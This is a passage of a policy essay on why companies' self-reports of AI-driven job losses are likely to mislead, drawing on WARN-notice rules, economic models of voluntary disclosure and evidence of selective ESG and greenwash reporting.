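# Corporate self-reporting on AI's effects on jobs: why it is likely to mislead and how to fix it

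## Where companies report AI's effects on jobs

US employers gave AI as a reason for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). New York's layoff form has had a checkbox for automation since March 2025, but no company ticked it in the first year, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

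The two counts cover different things. The national one comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts employers announce. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 cuts through November. The New York count covers notices that employers filed in that one state. The counts would differ somewhat even if every company were candid in both places. But the gap is large, and outsiders rely mostly on a company's own statements to learn how AI affects employment there.

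A company's disclosure is mandatory if a law or regulator requires it, and voluntary otherwise. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a law can require a company to file a report but let the company decide which job losses belong in it.

### Five reporting channels

Executives talk about AI and jobs in earnings calls, shareholder letters, interviews and annual filings. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and credited AI in a shareholder letter, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). The software company Oracle reported in its annual filing of June 2026 that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. Separately, it stated that AI deployment "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce." Readers cannot tell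 from those two statements how much of the 21,000 drop was due to AI.

Companies listed in the United States must file annual reports, which normally state how many people they employ but have no line for jobs that AI replaced. Auditors examine the financial accounts and do not test an executive's explanation of a layoff. US securities law forbids materially false or misleading statements, and both shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue over them. But layoffs tend to have several causes, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that an executive who named one of them was lying.

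Companies using this channel have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's effects on jobs. Investors like savings, which encourages AI washing, the practice of overstating a firm's use of AI or AI's part in a decision such as a layoff. Workers and the wider public like such savings much less. Fortune (2024) used the term "AI two-step" for the way companies shift their message between the two audiences. Carol Tomé, the chief executive of the delivery company UPS, had said that new technologies, including AI, helped make possible the largest layoffs in its 116-year history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers.

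Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, larger employers must give affected workers, the state and the local government 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* (2013) explains. These notices are called WARN notices. Some states have their own versions of the law, and New York's generally requires 90 days.

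Filing is compulsory, but officials do little to check the filings. The federal Labor Department has no power to investigate or enforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)*, so workers, their representatives or local governments have to sue. An employer that loses owes the workers back pay and benefits for each day of missing notice, and the Act also sets a civil penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government. New York can add its own penalty of up to $500 a day, under the rule in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, but an employer can avoid it by paying the workers what it owes them. These sums are all for failing to give notice, so on the face of the rules, an employer that files on time but leaves the automation box empty owes none of them. A knowingly false filing might break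 other laws, but someone would first have to show that the firm knew AI had caused the job losses.

Lawmakers are now adding AI to the rules for WARN notices. California's new law, which takes effect in July 2027, covers layoffs that AI or other automation caused "in whole or in substantial part". Employers will have to list in the notice the job functions they are automating, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). A Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 also ties WARN notices to AI, Giella reports.

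New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026. The act would require all publicly traded companies, and any other company with more than 50 employees, to send the state yearly estimates of how many workers they displaced or hired because of AI, and how many positions they left unfilled because of it. In August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, a bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require employers to report every quarter.

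Companies describe their effects on the environment, workers and society in sustainability reports, which are usually annual. This practice is often called corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting or environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. In CSR reporting, the older term, a company describes what it does for its workers, neighbours and surroundings, often beyond what the law requires. ESG reporting covers much the same topics in the form investors prefer, with indicators they can compare across companies, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, injury rates or staff turnover. Jobs belong to the "social" part of ESG reporting, so a company that wanted to report on AI and its own staff would have an obvious place to do it.

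Investors, rating agencies and campaigners read companies' sustainability reports. In the United States most of the content is voluntary, while the European Union requires many large companies to report under its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). Before writing, a company commonly carries out a materiality assessment to decide which topics are important enough to report, and it can exclude AI's effect on staff at that stage. Some companies pay an outside professional for assurance, a conclusion on whether the report is free of material error. Investors or consumers can sue over a false claim, but a company normally faces no consequences for leaving a topic out of a voluntary report.

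AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose models, publish research on how people use those models at work and which occupations might change as a result. Economists, journalists and legislators read it because developers hold usage data that nobody else has. The National Law Review reports that Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, suggested that New York consider working with AI labs instead of relying mainly on employers' reports. But developers publish this research voluntarily, and they choose which results to release about products they sell. Outsiders can check those results only to the extent that developers release the data. An error may damage a developer's reputation somewhat, but it probably has few other consequences unless investors relied on it. Usage data also don't show how employment changes. A developer can count how often people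 use a model to draft contracts, but it does not see their law firm's payroll.

Central banks and statistical agencies also survey companies in confidence and publish only the totals. Many of these surveys are voluntary, and the institutions running them seldom check a firm's answers about AI against its records. A firm usually faces no penalty for a wrong answer, but it also gains nothing from a flattering one. In an August 2025 New York Fed survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey, very few reported layoffs due to AI, although some had scaled back hiring. The survey overlapped in time and place with the checkbox's first year, so the empty boxes may be at least partly accurate. The survey also captured reduced hiring, which layoff notices miss because a firm doesn't have to file one when it leaves a vacancy unfilled.

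Surveys could be more reliable if someone checked the answers. Liya Palagashvili, a labour policy researcher at the Mercatus think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that linking survey answers to actual hiring and wages would improve the data, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

### Three ways a report can mislead

A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 employees. Over a year, it introduces a chatbot for claims, lays off 200 claims handlers, leaves 500 vacancies in the same department unfilled and hires 60 engineers to run the chatbot.

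The insurer could publish false figures, for instance by reporting 50 layoffs. It could also use selective disclosure, or cherry-picking (publishing favourable facts and leaving out unfavourable ones), to mislead readers with true statements. For example, it could publish a page about the 60 new engineering jobs and the hours of retraining without mentioning the 700 lost positions.

Or the insurer could choose a definition that produces the answer it wants. The definition determines which job changes are attributed to AI rather than to something else. If the board also had a cost target in mind, counting only jobs lost solely to AI gives a total of zero. If the insurer wants to attract investors, it can count every position that AI had any part in removing and announce 700.

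Outright lying is the smallest of these worries. Layoffs show up in payroll-tax and unemployment-insurance records, employees know roughly how many colleagues have gone, and courts are reasonably good at punishing provably false figures. A company that can create the same impression with true figures has little reason to take that risk. Selective disclosure often breaks no rule where reporting is voluntary. Even where reporting is mandatory, a company can use a definition that suits it and still pass an outside check, because the reviewer tests only whether the company followed its own stated method.

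New York's checkbox, which asks about "technological innovation or automation", leaves employers a lot of room for interpretation. According to the National Law Review, an employer may reasonably not know whether its use of AI falls under that phrase, or whether AI must be the sole reason for the layoffs or only a contributing one. Employers may also doubt that they have to answer, since the legislature never amended the statute to match the form, although Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, call the box mandatory. Two employers with identical layoffs could therefore answer differently in good faith, and an unchecked box could mean either no AI layoffs or many.

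More detailed laws may still leave it unclear which job losses to attribute to AI. New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover jobs lost "in whole or in part" to AI, while California's law requires at least a "substantial part", so a layoff in which AI was a minor factor would count only under New York's definition. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the New York bill. He told the National Law Review that it is ambiguous when AI has contributed to a cut, because most AI tools make workers more productive and do not replace them directly. He would put less weight on disclosure and more on retraining, but the ambiguity could equally be a reason to improve the definitions.

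### What ESG and CSR reporting can teach

Reports on AI and jobs are too new to have a track record. New York's checkbox dates from 2025, and California's rule has not started. The best available evidence for predicting where these reports will go wrong comes from ESG and CSR reporting, which has decades of history. Companies were in much the same position there. They held information that outsiders wanted, some of it embarrassing, and they had a say in the report's topics, methods and boundaries. Because the rules varied between countries and over time, researchers could compare what companies published voluntarily with what they published when required to. Researchers could also check some reports against records the companies had not written.

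The analogy is weakest at attribution. A power station can put a monitor in its chimney, or multiply the fuel it burns by the carbon content, and an inspector can repeat the measurement. No instrument registers that AI caused a job loss. Someone has to infer it from a subtraction:

effect of AI on jobs = actual headcount − counterfactual headcount

The counterfactual headcount is the number of people the firm would have employed had it not used AI, which payroll records don't show. Oracle ended its year with 141,000 employees. If it would have had 165,000 without AI, then AI reduced employment by 24,000, more than the entire recorded fall in headcount. If it would have shrunk to 145,000 anyway, then AI reduced employment by only 4,000. Both counterfactuals are hypothetical, and the published headcounts are consistent with either. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*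 treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI in the way some recent federal bills would require.

Reporting emissions, like reporting AI's effects on jobs, involves estimates and choices, especially about the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers. But a firm can simply count its employees, hires, departures and vacancies. Companies' record on ESG reporting should be a good guide to how they will report these counts, and a rougher guide to how they will explain what caused them to change.

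Reporting on AI and jobs also differs from emissions reporting in the direction of its errors. A company nearly always prefers to report lower emissions, but the number it prefers to report on AI and jobs depends on the audience, as UPS found when its chief executive's remarks to investors reached everyone else. Experience with emissions suggests that companies will select what they publish about AI and jobs, but it doesn't show whether a given figure is too high or too low. To judge that, the first thing to check is who the figure was meant for.

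## Why companies with something to hide can stay silent

A company can also publish no figure at all, but economists have a well-known argument that silence won't protect it from criticism. If readers treat silence as bad news, the companies with the best results will publish to set themselves apart. The next best will then publish to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked in practice, governments would hardly need disclosure laws.

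Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or print something vague, but may not lie. Buyers who read "at least six" conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed seven and charged more. They assume that an unlabelled box is empty. So the seller does best to print the true number, even if it is low and even if no one else sells apples.

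In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters to the purchase.

The same steps would apply to job losses. Suppose ten insurers have used AI to cut 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900 jobs, and that their readers dislike job cuts. If all ten stay silent, readers assume the average, 450. The five insurers with 400 cuts or fewer can improve their reputations by publishing. Readers then assume an average of 700 for the remaining five, so the insurers with 500 and 600 cuts publish. The insurer with 700 goes next, then the one with 800. Only the insurer with 900 cuts is still silent, and readers can work out its number.

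Companies plainly don't behave like this, as decades of sustainability reports show. The argument rests on three premises:

- Readers know that the company has the information.
- Publishing is free, and readers can verify what the company publishes.
- Readers are sceptical enough to assume the worst about a silent company.

Economists have dropped these premises one at a time to see how much silence results.

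### When publishing is costly

In 1983, the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises his finding that a manager who faces a fixed cost of disclosure publishes only results above some threshold, which rises with the cost.

A simple case gives a sense of the size of the effect. Score each firm's results from 0 to 1, where higher is better and every score is equally likely. Investors value a firm at the score they expect it to have, and publishing costs 0.1. If every firm below a threshold t stays silent, investors value a silent firm at the middle of that range, t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

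t − 0.1 = t/2, so t = 0.2

The bottom fifth of firms therefore stay silent. A cost of 0.2 would silence the bottom two-fifths, and a cost of 0.5 would silence everyone. Investors in this example value the silent firms correctly on average, but they can't tell the worst firm from one just below the threshold.

Writing a workforce report costs little when the payroll department already has the data. The more serious concern is giving away useful information. An insurer that publishes which claims work its chatbot took over also tells its competitors where the chatbot performs well. That is a fair reason to withhold details about tools and processes, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many people left each department.

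### When the company might not know

Managers also withhold information whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings, such as a forecast of annual profit. One explanation, proposed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and developed in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), is that a manager may not have the information. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or knows something bad, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have it.

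The same scale from 0 to 1 can show how many firms hide their results. Publishing is now free, but each firm has a chance p of having no measurement of its own result. A firm without a measurement has nothing to publish and can't prove it. A firm with a measurement publishes if its score is above a threshold x*.

The silent firms are then a mixture. A share p of all firms have no measurement, and their average score is 1/2. A further share (1 − p)x* have measured a result below the threshold, and their average score is x*/2. Investors value a silent firm at the average of the whole mixture, and a firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between that value and its own score:

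x* = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)x* × x*/2] / [p + (1 − p)x*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)x*² + 2px* − p = 0, and the positive solution is:

x* = √p / (1 + √p)

If p is 0.25, then 300 of 1,200 firms have no measurement. The other 900 have one, and the threshold is 1/3, so 300 of them stay silent and 600 publish. Investors see 600 silent firms and cannot tell which 300 have something to hide.

| Chance that a firm has no measurement | Informed firms that stay silent | Silent firms as a share of all firms | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
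|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 90% |

As p falls to zero, silence disappears and the original argument holds again. But silence declines slowly because the threshold depends on the square root of p. When only 1% of firms lack a measurement, 9% of the informed firms can still stay silent.

A law that makes firms measure something and keep records therefore weakens their excuse for silence, even if they don't have to publish the results. This works only if readers know about the requirement, because otherwise it doesn't change what they infer from a firm's silence.

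How plausibly a company can claim ignorance depends on the fact in question. A large employer can't plausibly claim not to know how many people it laid off last year, but it can plausibly claim not to know how many it would have employed without AI. For that figure, the probability p that the company doesn't know is high, and may stay high whatever the law requires. A dated record of which tasks the company automated, and which vacancies it cancelled afterwards, would not supply the figure, but the company could no longer say it had no idea whether AI played a part.

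Bad news from other sources can also end a company's silence. Jung and Kwon find that once investors receive such news, managers may release information they had been withholding to show that the situation is less bad than investors fear. An insurer that had said nothing about its claims department might start disclosing if unemployment records showed a jump in applications for benefits from its former staff.

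### When readers are too trusting

In both of these cases, readers draw the correct conclusion from silence, given what they can know, but real readers may not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The study also asked players what they believed, to separate senders' misjudgements of receivers from receivers' misjudgements of silence.

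Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

A laboratory game differs greatly from a stock market, where professional analysts have money at stake and years of practice. Still, the condition about feedback is a bad sign for reports on AI and jobs. A receiver who learns the hidden number after each round can work out what silence usually means, but someone trying to interpret a company's silence about AI layoffs may never learn the true figure, because nobody observes how many people the company would have employed without AI.

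A few trusting readers can protect quite a lot of silence. Return to the scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that every firm knows its score and can publish for free. Three-quarters of the market's valuation comes from readers who infer the correct average for silent firms, and a quarter comes from readers who give any silent firm 0.5. The threshold is then:

t = 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × t/2, so t = 0.2

So the bottom fifth of firms stay silent, the same share as when publishing costs 0.1. If trusting readers account for half of the valuation, a third of firms stay silent.

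Sceptical readers also have limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit. The buyer correctly infers that the omitted facts are no more favourable than the least favourable one reported, but learns nothing else about them. A company that devotes two pages of a long annual report to its workforce can similarly defend its choice of contents by saying that it had to leave something out.

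### When critics punish half-truths

The companies in these models mostly just choose whether to publish a single result. Actual reports tend to include some results and omit others. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models this selective disclosure, and defines greenwash as disclosing positive information about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the negative.

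BP often talked about its efforts against global warming, but activists denounced it at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Exxon, among the loudest sceptics of climate change, attracted less attention. Campaigners seemed to punish hypocrisy more than poor performance, so Lyon and Maxwell asked what a company would do if it expected this treatment.

The company in their model has two activities. Each one succeeds with probability r and adds u to the company's value, or fails and adds a smaller amount, d. Before reporting, the manager learns the outcome of each activity with probability θ. The manager can withhold an outcome but can't lie about it. If the manager reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. With probability α the activist proves that the manager hid a failure, and the company loses P. The expected penalty is therefore αP, and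 the most that a half-truth could ever gain is u − d. Their ratio measures how strongly the activist deters greenwash:

η = αP / (u − d)

Only a manager who knows of one success and one failure has a hard decision, because only that manager can tell a half-truth. The manager can report both outcomes, report only the success, or say nothing. The manager always reports only the success if η is zero, and never does if η is 1 or more.

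At low but positive values of η, what a company reports depends on its reputation. A company that everyone expects to fail reports both outcomes, because a success would be a pleasant surprise and a failure would surprise no one. A company that everyone expects to succeed says nothing, because reporting a success would gain it little and could expose it to a penalty. Companies in the middle have the most to gain from a half-truth and risk telling one. Near the boundaries between these groups, companies switch unpredictably between two strategies.

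Raising the penalty always reduces greenwash, but it doesn't always produce more information. Once η reaches 1, the manager with a mixed record reports everything if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and nothing if r is above it. Companies above this threshold, which Lyon and Maxwell call "uninformed greens", have good prospects but know little about their own effects. Harsher penalties can make them "clam up", while the "informed browns" below the threshold disclose more.

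Suppose that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and that a company succeeds 80% of the time but learns each outcome only half the time. It knows of one success and one failure. Reporting both would make it worth 1. Reporting only the success would make it worth about 1.67, so it does this if there is no penalty for leaving out the failure. If the expected penalty rises to 1, the company is better off reporting both than reporting only the success. But silence would still make it worth about 1.27, because investors think that it probably lacks the results and that the results are probably good. The company therefore reports nothing, and the public no longer learns even about the success.

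If the same company instead learns each outcome 90% of the time, investors suspect that it is hiding something when it stays silent, and they value it at only about 0.57. It therefore reports both outcomes. The penalty is unchanged, but with better measurement it now leads the company to disclose rather than stay silent. This is Dye's effect again, with θ in place of 1 − p.

Companies can't be relied on to improve their measurement voluntarily. In the model, a manager with a failure to hide would rather not have a good measurement system, because having one makes it hard to claim ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2000 study by Magali Delmas, which found that many US firms declined to adopt ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. An employer that doesn't want to discuss AI's effects on jobs could likewise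 decide not to track them, which is a reason to make measurement compulsory.

Field evidence is stronger for the model's prediction that pressure leads some companies to disclose more than for its prediction that pressure silences well-regarded ones. Lyon and Maxwell cite work by Erin Reid and Michael Toffel on the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which institutional investors press companies to publish their emissions. Companies in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, were more likely than others to respond to shareholder resolutions by disclosing. The evidence for the second prediction is mostly interviews in which managers worried that publicising good works would look self-serving.

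The model also assumes that the activist investigates only companies that boast. A union or a newspaper could investigate silent employers too, and silence would then protect them less. But a regulator that punishes only misleading claims about AI and jobs behaves much like the model's activist, and should expect some employers to respond by making no claims.

### When investors and workers want different answers

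All these models assume that readers agree on which news is good. Readers mostly agree about emissions, but investors and workers often disagree about job cuts. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* quotes Lyon on the same problem in environmental reporting: "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely."

Disagreement among audiences weakens unravelling even when a company has to address them all at once. A sceptical investor takes silence as a sign that AI has saved nothing, while a sceptical worker takes it to mean that AI has replaced many people. Employers with the largest savings have a reason to publish if investors matter more to them, and those with the fewest job losses do if workers and regulators matter more. If the two pressures nearly cancel out, hardly any company gains from publishing, and a small cost is enough to stop it. In the earlier example,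 a publishing cost of 0.1 kept a fifth of firms silent. If opposing audiences cut the benefit of a better score to a fifth, the same cost would keep all of them silent.

Companies can often speak to each audience separately, however. The hypothetical insurer could truthfully attribute either 700 lost positions or none to AI, depending on its definition. Let B be what it gains if investors hear the high number, and C what it loses if workers and regulators hear it. There is a chance q that what it tells investors reaches the others. In that case it loses C after all, plus a further amount K for having contradicted itself. If investors go on believing the high number either way, the insurer's options are worth:

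- high number to everyone: B − C
- low number to everyone: 0
- high number to investors, low number to workers and regulators: B − q(C + K)

Telling two stories is the best choice when q, the chance of exposure, is below the smaller of B and C, divided by C + K. If B is $10 million, C is $6 million and K is $2 million, the insurer tells two stories when the chance of exposure is below 75%. Raising K to $14 million lowers that threshold to 30%.

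K is probably small for statements about AI and jobs, because nobody can count the jobs that AI removed. A company whose two statements conflict can reply that it used a different definition in each. In Grossman's example, by contrast, the seller could not label a box of six apples as holding seven, because a buyer could count them.

Regulators could raise both q and K by placing a company's layoff notices next to its statements to investors. The insurer would then have to give everyone the same number, though not necessarily the true one. It would give the high number if B were $10 million and C were $6 million, and the low number if those amounts were reversed. To get a figure that doesn't depend on which audience matters more, regulators would also have to stop the company from choosing the definition.

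## How companies selected what to publish in sustainability reports

According to the models, a company with a mixed record will often publish only the favourable part. Researchers have tested this on real companies by comparing what the companies published with other evidence, such as fuel records, news coverage or staff profiles.

The techniques they found would work for AI and jobs too. Take the hypothetical insurer that laid off 200 claims handlers, left 500 vacancies unfilled and hired 60 engineers. It could use any of them without printing a false number:

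| Technique | What the insurer could publish |
|---|---|
| Choosing the indicators | Hires and training hours, but not unfilled vacancies |
| Choosing the boundary | Figures for the technology department alone, which grew by 60 |
| Choosing the baseline | A comparison with an internal forecast of 1,000 lost positions, so that losing 700 looks like saving 300 |
| Leaving out events | A review of the year that skips the layoffs in claims |
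| Making vague commitments | A promise to put people first when using AI |

### Choosing harmless indicators

A company can disclose a lot and still leave out what matters most. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, looked for this in 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a research firm that identified which pollutants and natural resources were relevant to each company, recorded which of them the company published worldwide figures for, and put a dollar value on the damage from each pollutant or resource.

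The measure is a subtraction:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of environmental damage those indicators cover

In a 2014 working version of the paper, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railway with 27 relevant pollutants. It looks very open because it publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of the damage. Its score is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that publishes only its few most harmful indicators gets a negative score, and one that publishes everything gets zero.

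The same subtraction would work for jobs. The insurer's chatbot affected 760 positions, counting hires, layoffs and unfilled vacancies. If the insurer publishes only the hires and layoffs, it discloses two of the three indicators (0.67) but 260 of the 760 positions (0.34), so it scores 0.67 − 0.34 = 0.33.

The worst polluters were less selective about what they disclosed than cleaner companies. In the working version of the paper, a company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored about 0.10 lower on the selectivity scale, or nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel's explanation is that campaigners and journalists already watch heavy polluters, so someone is likely to notice an omission. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in countries with stronger civil liberties, which fits that explanation. Neither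 condition made much difference to how selective companies were in general.

Companies with shares listed on a foreign stock exchange, which exposes them to stricter expectations of openness, were also less selective. They scored −0.106 on average, compared with −0.051 for the others. Both averages are below zero, so by this measure the typical company was not hiding its worst indicators.

A weakness in the measure could account for part of the result. Greenhouse gases cause most of the environmental damage from steel and cement production, so a cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a very low score for selectivity, even though it has left out nearly every indicator. Some heavy polluters may therefore look candid merely because they report carbon. The statistical controls for industry and for the Kyoto climate treaty reduce this problem but probably don't remove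 it. Trucost also used each company's revenue and the average pollution of its industries to estimate damage, so the figures can't fully distinguish a clean steelmaker from a dirty one.

If scrutiny is the right explanation, the employers most likely to report selectively on AI and jobs are the ones nobody is watching. For example, unions and reporters are much less likely to read the workforce page of an insurer that quietly lets vacancies lapse than that of a company that announces thousands of AI layoffs.

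### Reporting only the projects that went well

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the US Energy Department to set up a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas emissions and reductions, usually known as 1605(b) after the section of the Act. To attract participants, the department made the original rules "intentionally flexible", as it explained in *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). Companies could choose which gases to report and whether to cover their total emissions or just a single project. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations had taken part.

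Companies could also choose their own baseline for comparison. According to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE’s voluntary climate registry program*, it could be any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical figure.

Suppose a utility emitted 10 million tonnes in 1990 and emits 11.5 million now. It has refitted one power station, which saves 200,000 tonnes a year, and can report that saving as a reduction. Or it can argue that its emissions would otherwise have reached 12 million, and report a reduction of 500,000. A reader given either figure would not learn that the utility's emissions had risen by 15%.

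Electric, gas and sanitary companies supplied 86% of the projects in the registry for 2004, according to the Energy Information Administration. Electric utilities were unusually easy to check because they had to give federal regulators detailed figures on the fuel they burned. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared what companies had told the registry with data on their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas companies that stayed out of the registry cut their emissions.

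An earlier version of the study covered eight years of reports. According to Grist, 323 of the 550 reports that Kim and Lyon analysed coincided with an actual increase in emissions. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* describes this as about 60% of companies, but the figure counts reports, and one utility could file several. Lyon told Norris in *Power Plants Dirtier Than Claimed*: "The company will tell you the good stuff and not the bad stuff".

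Participants tended to be larger and under stronger regulatory pressure than the companies that stayed out, which gave them a reason to want credit for reductions on an official record. Joining the registry had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed, so it probably didn't make companies pollute more. Growth in output may explain part of the rise in emissions. But someone who used the registry to find out whether a company's emissions were falling would still have got the wrong answer.

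One hundred power companies had reported emissions reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999, but the industry's carbon dioxide emissions had risen 20.3% since 1990, according to NRDC, an environmental group.

The Energy Department tightened the rules in 2006 by creating two levels of participation. A large emitter now had to supply data for the whole organisation to "register" its reductions, but could still file a simpler account if it only wanted to "report" them. Some companies and other commenters had asked for equal recognition for all participants. The department refused because large emitters would then have had little reason to pay for a full inventory. It also said it had no legal power to make participation compulsory, so a company that wanted to hide unfavourable data could still choose the simpler level or not take part.

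Even these rules may not last. In May 2025 the Department of Energy proposed to drop certification and independent verification (*Rescinding Reporting Requirements, Certification, Independent Verification, and DOE Review*, 2025). A year later it issued a rule that would make more than 20 regulations expire, including the greenhouse gas guidelines, according to Marshall's *DOE moves to sunset ‘outdated’ regulations* (2026). It withdrew that rule in July 2026 and sent the plan through the ordinary public comment process (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026).

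The hypothetical baseline is the part of this history that matters most for AI and jobs, because the number of people a company would have employed without AI is also a hypothetical baseline. An employer that sets its own baseline can report nearly any effect it likes.

Reports can also mislead when a company changes which operations it counts. E&E News' *‘Unrig the data.’ How utilities embellish carbon cuts* reports that critics faulted a reporting template from EEI, a trade group for US utilities, because it set no standard for baseline years or for the emissions of plants that a company had sold. A utility could therefore sell a coal plant and count the drop in its emissions as progress. Similarly, an employer that transfers its call centre to a contractor, which then replaces the staff with AI, could truthfully report that it had laid off nobody because of AI.

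### Leaving out the bad news

Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, checked 23 sustainability reports for 2007, 11 from energy companies and 12 from mining companies, against news coverage. All were graded A or A+, the highest grades under the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a widely used set of reporting guidelines, and outside reviewers had verified most of them. Under the guidelines, companies should give a balanced account of their good and bad performance.

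Five researchers searched newspapers, journals, government documents and campaigners' websites for damaging events that involved these companies in 2007. They counted an event only if it fell under a GRI indicator and appeared in at least two independent sources. They found 116, including spills, lawsuits and conflicts with local residents.

The companies clearly reported only 10% of these events, gave vague or partial accounts of 36%, and left out the other 54%. Boiral's abstract gives the share "not reported" as 90% because it counts the vague or partial accounts as omissions.

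BP gave one of the clearer accounts, disclosing that it had paid a $12 million fine in Alaska and was on probation there. The German energy company RWE was more evasive. While the European Commission was investigating it for suspected abuse of its market position, its report stressed its commitment to fair competition and mentioned only that the Commission wanted independent companies to run RWE's networks. Shell left out lawsuits by some of its Ethiopian and Malaysian employees over alleged discrimination in hiring, although one GRI indicator specifically covers discrimination.

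The photographs in the reports had the same slant. Boiral classified 1,258 that related to sustainability, and 29% of them showed unspoiled nature. Only ten photographs in all the reports clearly showed pollution.

News coverage is an imperfect measure. Some of the events were unproven accusations, and a company could reasonably consider a few of them too minor to include. The study also covers only one year and two industries with many accidents and disputes. Still, it would take a great many borderline cases to explain a rate of 10%, particularly among companies with top grades. A high GRI grade meant that a report covered a wide range of indicators, not that it covered the worst events under each one.

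Someone could repeat the exercise for AI and jobs, using layoff notices and news reports instead of spills and lawsuits. It would work for large layoffs but would miss most unfilled vacancies, as the notices do.

### Making promises instead of giving results

Companies can make a commitment more easily than they can achieve a result. They can also benefit from it right away, while outsiders may have to wait years to find out whether they kept it. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* cites research by Delmas and colleagues (2013) suggesting that companies may be rewarded for environmental processes, such as a commitment to lower emissions, rather than for outcomes.

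Boiral found that companies made many general statements of support for good causes but reported little about what they had done for them. The Mexican mining company Peñoles, for example, listed at least thirty associations it belonged to.

Companies can also appear to take part while disclosing little. Stanny (2013), in *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms*, studied how S&P 500 companies responded to the Carbon Disclosure Project's questionnaire from 2006 to 2008. Many answered without saying how much they emitted or how they had calculated the amount. Answers became more informative over the three years, so a questionnaire that starts out weak may still improve.

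An employer's pledge to retrain staff whose work AI takes over belongs in this category unless it comes with a number and a date. For example, the insurer could promise "new opportunities" to all 200 of its former claims handlers, and sending them a link to its vacancies page would be enough to keep the promise.

### What companies said about diversity and whom they employed

The closest precedent for corporate reporting on AI and jobs is how companies described the diversity of their own staff. *Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) compared what US public companies told investors about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) with the people they employed.

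The researchers measured how much companies discussed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) by counting DEI terms in about 1.4 million documents that companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2008 to 2021. They measured workforce diversity as the share of US employees who were female or non-white, using estimates from Revelio Labs, a firm that collects online profiles and résumés and infers people's gender and ethnicity from their names and locations. The resulting dataset had 47,334 observations, each covering one company in one year.

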